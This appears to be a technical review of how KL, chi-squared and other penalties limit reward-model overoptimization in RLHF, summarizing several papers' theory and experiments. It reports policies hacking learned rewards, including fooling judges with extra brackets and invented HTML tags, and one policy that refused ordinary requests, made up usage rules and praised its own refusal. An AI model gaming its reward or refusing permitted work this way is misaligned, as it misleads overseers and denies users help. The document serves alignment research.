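In one idealized case, an ensemble and a distance penalty are almost the same thing. Suppose that people rate $N$ responses sampled from the reference policy, and that the reward model simply averages the ratings of each distinct response, without learning anything about one response from another. A response with reference probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ then gets about $N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ ratings. If a single rating has variance $s^2$, the variance of that response's average is $s^2/(N\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. With independent errors, the variance of the policy's expected reward is

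$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\frac{s^2}{N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{s^2}{N}\Big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

If each member of an ensemble were trained on a fresh sample of ratings, the standard deviation of their estimates of the policy's expected reward would be the square root of this amount. Subtracting that standard deviation from the mean estimate would penalize the policy for its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and the penalty would shrink as the number of ratings grew.

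Real reward models generalize from one response to another, which is why people use them. A model trained on many short, correct answers may score a new one reliably even if the reference policy would almost never have written it. The members of an ensemble can agree on that answer's score, in which case pessimism subtracts nothing, but a distance penalty still lowers the score because the answer is rare under the reference policy.

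The two methods therefore differ in which rewards count as possible. With an ensemble, the possible rewards depend on the comparisons and on how the members learn. If people compare a thousand responses like C and reject nearly all of them, the members will all come to give C a low reward. With a distance penalty, the possible rewards depend on the reference policy's probabilities and, at most, a correlation describing the proxy's overall quality. The thousand comparisons would not change a KL penalty with a fixed β.

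The same difference can favour the distance penalty. If all the members overrate C in the same way, the ensemble includes no reward under which C is bad. The adversary behind a distance penalty can still choose such a reward, because its choices depend only on how rarely the reference policy produces C.

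## Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The adversary behind the KL penalty can lower a response's reward by at most β times the logarithm of its rarity, so if an exploit outscores ordinary responses by much more than this, the best policy will produce it most of the time. The penalty is therefore too weak if reward models' errors grow faster than the logarithm of a response's rarity. There are two arguments that they may, one based on the size of extreme errors and the other on how little the training comparisons reveal about rare responses.

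### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose we sample many responses from the reference policy and record how often the proxy reward exceeds some high value $x$. The rewards are light-tailed if this frequency falls at least as fast as some exponential function of $x$, as it does for a normal distribution. They are heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{ax}\,P(r>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0$$

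For example, if $P(r>x)=1/x^2$ for $x$ above 1, one response in a million scores above 1,000. With the light tail $P(r>x)=e^{-x}$, only two in a billion score above 20.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy tails. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an expected proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

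The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and otherwise keep all proportions as they were. Each of these responses is worth more than $t$, so the mean rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}$$

A heavy tail means that $\log(1/P(r>t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$. Dividing by $t$ therefore sends the cost to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at $c$. With the $1/x^2$ tail, the numbers are:

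| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | at least about 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | at least about 100 | 0.002 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | at least about 1,000 | 0.00003 |

With the exponential tail, by contrast, 0.006 nats can raise the mean by no more than 0.11.

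Increasing the KL coefficient β doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. The highest achievable value of the penalized objective is β log Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, and this average is infinite for every β.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can gain almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The word "catastrophic" fits the wasted optimization better than it fits the typical response, because the policies in the table behave like the reference policy at least 99.9% of the time.

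The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. If the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises, because the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from huge errors.

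### When light-tailed errors do no harm

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging converse result. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Expected true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Since the proxy reward $r$ is the true reward plus an error, this factor equals $e^{\text{true}/\beta}$ times $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. Because the errors are independent of the true reward, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, and it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. As long as that average is finite, the policy gains as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence. For example, if the true reward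 and the error are normal with variances 1 and ½, then at β = 0.5 the true reward rises by 2, the proxy reward rises by 3, and 1 of the 3 nats of KL divergence comes from the errors.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models probably violate it. Errors that merely average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. In their counterexample, true reward has a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores then come from these ordinary responses, so optimization can't push the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because responses near the top of the range need slightly less luck, but the point stands.)

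### How likely heavy tails are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, but a chat model is much closer to a realistic reference policy than random tokens are. Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and 16,000 samples provide little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000.

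Light tails and independence together would rule out overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, meaning that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike. If so, heavy tails don't cause overoptimization in current reward models. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than open ones.

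Training may also fail to find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues expect that proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely rise together under an ordinary penalty. PPO learns from responses it samples, so it would seldom encounter a one-in-a-million exploit early on. They consider the danger greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy can then raise its proxy reward most easily by making its rare exploits more extreme, sacrificing quality in its other responses to do so.

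The problem can't arise if each response's reward is bounded, as it is when a program marks answers right or wrong. Bounding only the average reward doesn't prevent it, because a policy can reach that bound with a few extreme responses while keeping KL divergence low. Bounding rewards can also be a mistake when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

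In reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which is based on the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\alpha-1}$ over the policy's responses. It proves that fixing this divergence limits how high the proxy reward can go, provided that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive θ, up to constants. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as $1/x^2$.

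At α = 2, Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²), so limiting it also limits the chi-squared divergence. In the table's first row, the KL divergence is 0.006 but the chi-squared divergence is about 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives the same kind of protection for any proxy reward with finite variance. Neither result shows that a gain in proxy reward reflects a gain in true reward.

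### Coverage

The second argument needs no extreme errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider training from a fixed set of comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. They measure how well these data cover a policy π with

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

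The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, and higher values mean worse coverage. A policy that always gives one response with reference probability $p$ has a coefficient of $1/p$, which is the average number of samples the reference policy needs to produce that response. For best-of-n, the coefficient is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$ for large $n$.

The coefficient bounds the reward model's error in estimating π's gain over the reference policy. If the model's typical error on pairs of reference responses is ε, the bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. For best-of-100, whose KL divergence is only 3.6 nats, the bound is about 7ε.

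Now compare the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with some other policy $\pi^*$ that we would have been happy to get. If training simply maximizes the proxy reward, $\hat\pi$ can fall short of $\pi^*$ by as much as

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}$$

The second term is the trouble. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so a useful guarantee requires data that cover every candidate. Suppose instead that training subtracts a penalty of $b\,C(\pi)$. The limit becomes

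$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+b\,C(\pi^*)+\Big[\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}-b\,C(\hat\pi)\Big]$$

The bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4b)$, however poorly the data cover $\hat\pi$. With the best choice of $b$, the whole expression is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, so the data only need to cover the comparison policy $\pi^*$. Pessimistic methods typically have guarantees of this kind.

A KL penalty doesn't keep the reward model's possible error small. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million. The error on that response can be as large as 1,000ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, while the penalty is 13.8β, where β is the penalty's weight. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the guarantees for PPO and direct preference optimization depend on the data covering every candidate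 policy.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how a KL penalty can be too weak with a prompt that has an ordinary response worth ½, which the reference policy gives half the time, and two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0. With 100 comparisons, each rare response has a reference probability of 0.5%. About 13% of datasets then contain neither, and the reward model may confuse the two. If it does, the best policy under a KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives the worthless response 60% of the time. Under Huang and colleagues' own penalty, the best policy gives it 3% of the time.

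In this small example, a KL penalty can still do well if β is about 0.2. The paper's claim that no β works rests on a more elaborate construction. The paper's own method also needs tuning, because its best coefficient depends on how well the data cover the unknown policy $\pi^*$. According to the paper, it is unclear how to choose that coefficient from data.

The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be circular. The bound shows how the amount of data needed grows with coverage, but it contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward, which makes it too loose for a developer to use to decide how many comparisons to collect.

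### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself. If training makes a response a million times more likely instead of a thousand times, the contribution of each such response to the KL average only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, while its contribution to the chi-squared average increases a thousandfold.

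Huang and colleagues use a mixed penalty, β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. If $z$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, the best policy satisfies

$$z+\log z=\frac{r-\text{constant}}{\beta}$$

With the KL penalty alone, the left side would be $\log z$, so $z$ would grow exponentially with the reward. Here, once $z$ is well above 1, it grows roughly in proportion to the reward. If rewards span a range $R$, no response can become more than about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely (up to a constant factor), compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty alone.

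The difference is large in the earlier three-response example, where C is a one-in-a-thousand exploit with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −2:

| β | KL penalty: P(C) | KL penalty: true reward | Mixed penalty: P(C) | Mixed penalty: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.003 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.257 | −0.342 | 0.005 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | −1.976 | 0.010 | 0.181 |
| 0.25 | above 0.999 | −2.000 | 0.021 | 0.278 |
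| 0.1 | above 0.999 | −2.000 | 0.055 | 0.587 |

A KL penalty of any strength could not raise the true reward above 0.119. With the mixed penalty and β between 0.1 and 0.5, C's probability ratio is only five to eight times that of the better answer, B, and C starts out so rare that B gains far more probability. As β falls, the true reward peaks at about 0.73, near β = 0.07, before C starts to take over.

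The mixed penalty works here because the exploit is much rarer than the good answer. If C were an excellent answer, the mixed penalty at β = 1 would limit it to 0.5%, while the KL penalty would let it reach 26%.

Chi-squared divergence is also awkward to compute for long texts. If a policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the log-ratio is only 69, but the ratio is about 10³⁰, so a single sampled response can dominate the estimate. Huang and colleagues clip these terms in their training loss.

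### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues used the mixed penalty in direct preference optimization with a one-line change, replacing $\log z$ in the loss with $z+\log z$. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's. The win rates below are averages over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | Mixed penalty | Standard method (KL) |
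|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The first row is the usual setting for direct preference optimization, and the two methods do equally well there. The mixed penalty's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, since the mixed penalty adds a second term to the first and kept the policy much closer to the reference. The experiment shows that the mixed penalty is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it improves the best result.

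Laidlaw and colleagues tested the two penalties separately in PPO, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They report the median gold reward over five seeds, with the standard deviation, at the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
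| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

The KL penalty prevented the collapse and improved on the reference policy. Chi-squared did better by 0.13, which is within the spread of the KL runs, so this experiment is weak evidence that chi-squared reaches a higher reward. (With a small enough coefficient, neither penalty prevented the collapse.)

The better case for chi-squared is its consistency. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies with the reference policy, the chi-squared runs won 52.0% to 54.0% of the time. The KL runs won 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five ended in reward hacking even at the best coefficient. That failure had little effect on the gold reward, whose standard deviation across the KL runs is only 0.27, so the gold model may have shared some of the proxy's errors. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this failure happens.

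### Later work and current practice

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use the same coverage measure to study best-of-n in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They analyze a softer version that draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In their theory and experiments, this reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. Neither version can make a response more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the response must appear among the n draws before either version can return it. Raising the probability of an exploit from one in a million to one in a thousand would therefore take at least 1,000 draws.

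Work from 2026 mostly accepts the criticism of KL without retesting it. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) calls KL divergence insufficiently robust and cites the mixed chi-squared penalty as a stronger alternative, then develops theory for the family of penalties that average a convex function of the probability ratio. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty can still let a policy collapse onto a few high-reward patterns, and that researchers training on checkable answers have mainly used other divergences to keep responses varied. To counter late overoptimization, when training reward rises as validation accuracy collapses, it mixes in samples from outside the current policy.

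Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, and that many other regularization techniques are used for one generation of models and then dropped. Developers may keep using the KL penalty as much for convenience as for its results, because they can compute it from token probabilities they already have.

### Penalties on actions and on whole trajectories

For an agent that acts over many steps, a penalty on each action can be too weak whichever divergence it uses. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation, small reductions in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. If doses vary independently and normally, for example, a policy that lowers the average dose by a tenth of a standard deviation has a KL divergence of 0.005 nats per dose. After 1,000 doses, the total is on average lower by 100 times the standard deviation of a single dose, while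 the standard deviation of the total is only about 32 times that of a single dose. The average divergence per dose is still 0.005 nats, but the divergence between the distributions of totals is 5 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any penalty on average per-action divergence, including chi-squared, can fail in this way. For each such penalty, they construct a task in which some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true reward than the reference policy. They instead penalize divergence between the two policies' distributions of states and actions. This takes more computation than a token-level KL penalty because they have to train a separate network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's.

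The results varied by task. In the traffic simulation, a KL penalty on actions worked well, with a true reward of −1.33 (in thousands), compared with −2.28 for the reference policy and −57.38 without a penalty. In a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, the same penalty gave −12.20, barely above the reference policy's −12.26, while a KL penalty on the states reached gave −10.24. In the insulin simulation, penalizing the distribution of states and actions mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Penalties on that distribution gave −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on states is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards.

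For ordinary text generation, a KL penalty on tokens is also a penalty on whole trajectories. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are equal if the policy is the only source of randomness and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets both conditions because the state is just the prompt and the tokens written so far. An agent with tools usually meets neither, since search results change and many sequences of commands can leave a folder in the same state.

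## What experiments show about the KL penalty

A KL penalty could help by producing policies with more true reward at the same distance from the reference policy, or simply by stopping training before overoptimization sets in. Researchers can distinguish these effects by plotting gold reward against KL divergence. The best gold reward reached at each divergence forms the reward-KL frontier, and a penalty that only stops training sooner does not change this frontier.

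### A stopping point on the same curve

Gao and colleagues ran this test in 2022 with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained the policy with PPO under several KL penalties and found that its gold reward depended only on how far it had moved from the initial policy. A run with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against distance as a run without one, but settled partway along it. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, or ending training before exploitation of the reward model's errors lowers the gold reward.

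The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, presumably because it discourages changes unrelated to reward. But it did not measurably increase the gold reward.

A little algebra shows how β sets the stopping point. In these experiments, proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. If it grows by $m$ for each unit of $d$, the penalized objective is

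$$m\,d-\beta\,d^2$$

which is highest at $d=m/(2\beta)$. With $m=0.2$, training settles at 25 nats if β is 0.02 and at 100 nats if β is 0.01, so halving β quadruples the KL divergence. Under the 2022 formula, gold reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the best β is therefore $m/(2e^{a/b-1})$. Developers can read $m$ off the training curve. To find $a$ and $b$ they need gold rewards or human judgements, which they would also need to choose a good moment for early stopping.

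A penalty can therefore be useful without improving the frontier. With a suitable β, a run stays near the peak however long it continues, whereas an unpenalized run moves past the peak unless someone stops it. This complicates the comparison in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, where the KL penalty looks very good beside unpenalized runs that had collapsed, because those runs may have passed through a good policy before collapsing.

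Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also don't know why PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

New comparisons should improve the frontier, at least in theory. Suppose developers divide training into $k$ stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

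$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as high and occurs at $k$ times the distance. This can't hold for very large $k$ because the formula fails at short distances. Gao and colleagues left the prediction for others to test.

### The implicit penalty in direct preference optimization

The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so DPO might offer the same protection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

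With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as smaller values of β let the policy move farther. Runs with a small β often performed best after a quarter of the data, then got worse before finishing one pass through the comparisons. The smallest model moved farthest and overoptimized almost immediately. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well as the formula.

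The losses help to explain why β gives so little protection. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The losses for DPO and IPO are

$$\text{DPO: }\;\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right)\qquad\qquad\text{IPO: }\;(\beta\Delta-1)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so if labelers have judged a pair only once, its loss puts no limit on Δ. The IPO loss is lowest at Δ = 1/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1, and rises beyond that. In the experiments, IPO kept the policy closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

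Another problem is that these losses depend only on responses in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equally often, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each of them half the time as for one that gives each 0.1% of the time and the unrated response 99.8% of the time. PPO's penalty would count such a shift, because PPO computes it on the policy's own responses.

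### Five penalty weights against one judge

In newer experiments, the reward often comes from a language model that grades responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained policies against these smaller judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

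When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and usually allowed a higher peak. To test whether a KL penalty would prevent it, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters, at β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Based on gpt-oss-120b's scores, the policy hacked the reward similarly at all five settings.

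They describe this as consistent with the 2022 result, but it makes the penalty look less useful, because in Gao and colleagues' experiment a larger penalty at least made training settle earlier. The new result holds only for the range of β tested, since the best policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, and a large enough β must therefore prevent hacking. That range includes ordinary values, such as Ziegler and colleagues' 0.03 and 0.1.

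GRPO may have weakened the penalty. It divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the eight scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, this multiplies the differences between them by five, which has the same effect as dividing β by five. As a policy's responses all approach the top score, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty has less and less effect. This is only a possible explanation, and the comparison covers one policy and one judge.

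The gold judge was also easy to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained another set of judges to reason before scoring. One with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against it without a KL penalty still earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The researchers read about 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented usage rules that prohibited them, and added a note praising its own refusal. Changing the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate creative-writing benchmark, preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

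A rising gold score from a single judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The five-setting experiment still counts against the KL penalty, because the gold judge detected the hacking there, but this weakness limits what we can conclude from any frontier measured with a gold model.

### Learned rewards and checkable answers

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, obtained results more favourable to the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using a reward model that had learned from GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1-Nano then compared the policies' responses with reference answers. The win rates were:

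| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Runs with a KL penalty beat runs without one at every size, even though Ackermann and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its win rate during training. Early stopping alone therefore doesn't explain the penalty's advantage in these runs, contrary to the 2022 result. The difference may come from the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues used a simplified form of GRPO without PPO's limit on each update, so limiting how far the model moved depended more on the explicit penalty.

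The comparison is noisy, though. Across three repeats of the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from supervised fine-tuning onwards, the KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a spread more than twice its lead over no penalty. The penalty's result also came from the best of up to five values of β, between 0.03 and 0.15, whereas the unpenalized runs had no β to tune.

A second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed the source of the reward. In one version a program checked the answer. In the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded it from 1 to 5, with the correct answer in front of it. Accuracy on the test problems was:

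| Source of reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 56.2 ± 1.0% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty cost the smaller policy about 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the language model as judge, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this. Unpenalized policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. (The larger policy's results come from single runs, and β was fixed at 0.05, so a smaller β might have cost less in the experiment with the program.)

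This is the clearest evidence here that the value of a KL penalty depends on the reward. If the reward has few errors to exploit, the penalty mostly prevents useful learning.

### Moving the reference policy

In the experiments described so far, the reference policy stayed frozen throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues also tried reference resets, in which the current policy replaces the reference policy about every 200 steps. The penalty then applies only to movement since the last reset.

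In theory, resets do nothing that a smaller β wouldn't do. If each stage reaches its best policy, it multiplies the probabilities from the stage before by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for a single run with a coefficient of β/k. In the earlier three-response example, three stages at β = 3 would lead to the same policy as one run at β = 1, which gave the exploit a quarter of the time.

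The experiments came out differently. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The win rates against human-written summaries were:

| Model | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
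| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The Pythia 1B experiment used fixed-reference penalties from 0.03 to 0.08 and penalties with resets from 0.2 to 0.4. When gold reward was plotted against KL divergence from the initial policy, the runs with resets did better than those with any of the fixed-reference penalties. Resets therefore improved the frontier in this experiment, unlike the penalties Gao and colleagues tested.

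A weaker penalty doesn't account for the gain from resetting the reference policy. Lowering β at each stage to match the formula, while keeping the original reference policy, helped less than resetting. In another comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward as a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. The best policies are the same in theory, so the difference must come from the path training takes and how close it gets to them.

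However, resets are not reliably better than an ordinary penalty. On AlpacaFarm, they scored half a point higher than the penalty for the smallest model and lower for the other two. They also need many more training steps, because the benefit seems to come from continuing each stage after the reward has stopped rising.

### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to the shape of the proxy reward. Late in each stage, the gradient (how steeply the reward rises as the policy's parameters change) gets smaller. Small random changes to the parameters also lower the reward less, and the reward model predicts the gold model's preferences more accurately on the policy's responses. The researchers infer that training has moved to a flatter part of the proxy reward, where the reward model makes fewer mistakes.

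The argument for this is that similar responses should have similar true rewards. If adding a few brackets to an answer raises its proxy reward sharply, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one of the two versions. A policy that depends on such a trick is at a narrow peak in proxy reward, so a small change in its parameters would remove much of that reward.

They therefore tried penalizing the gradient directly. With $J$ as the expected proxy reward and γ as the weight of the penalty, training maximizes

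$$J(\pi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\pi)\rVert^2$$

The algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient is changing, and the algorithm uses this to estimate the update that would shrink it. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

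Without any KL penalty, the gradient penalty had the best result in every column of the AlpacaFarm table and every row of the GSM8K table. In a separate test, a strong gradient penalty made the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been before reinforcement learning began, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did.

If a reward model overrates all long answers by a similar amount, the error covers a broad, flat region, and the gradient penalty doesn't push the policy out of it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flat but incorrect regions could even make their method cause reward hacking, though they did not observe this. Their proof also assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas text is made of discrete tokens. The results are promising, but they come from models of at most 3 billion parameters and don't yet show that larger training runs can do without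 a KL penalty.

### Conservative training before online training

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons before using reinforcement learning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a large β in the first stage makes reward hacking worse in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further against the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

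The experiment can't support the conclusion. It has only three values of β and no reported repeat runs. Three results can come in six orders, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six, which is too often for the 0.05 significance level that the paper reports. The penalty in the second stage is also proportional to β, so the runs differ in both stages, and the experiment can't show which stage caused the difference in results.

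The damage measure has a more serious problem. It starts from the gap

$$\frac{\text{proxy reward now}}{|\text{proxy reward at the start}|+\varepsilon}-\frac{\text{accuracy now}}{|\text{accuracy at the start}|+\varepsilon}$$

and adds up the gap over time, ignoring negative values. Here ε is about 0.0000001 and only prevents division by zero. In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million. The formula would produce such a number if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later batch had about 36% correct. If that is what happened, any batch with a correct answer counted as free of hacking, so the run with the smallest β may look safe merely because its first batch went badly.

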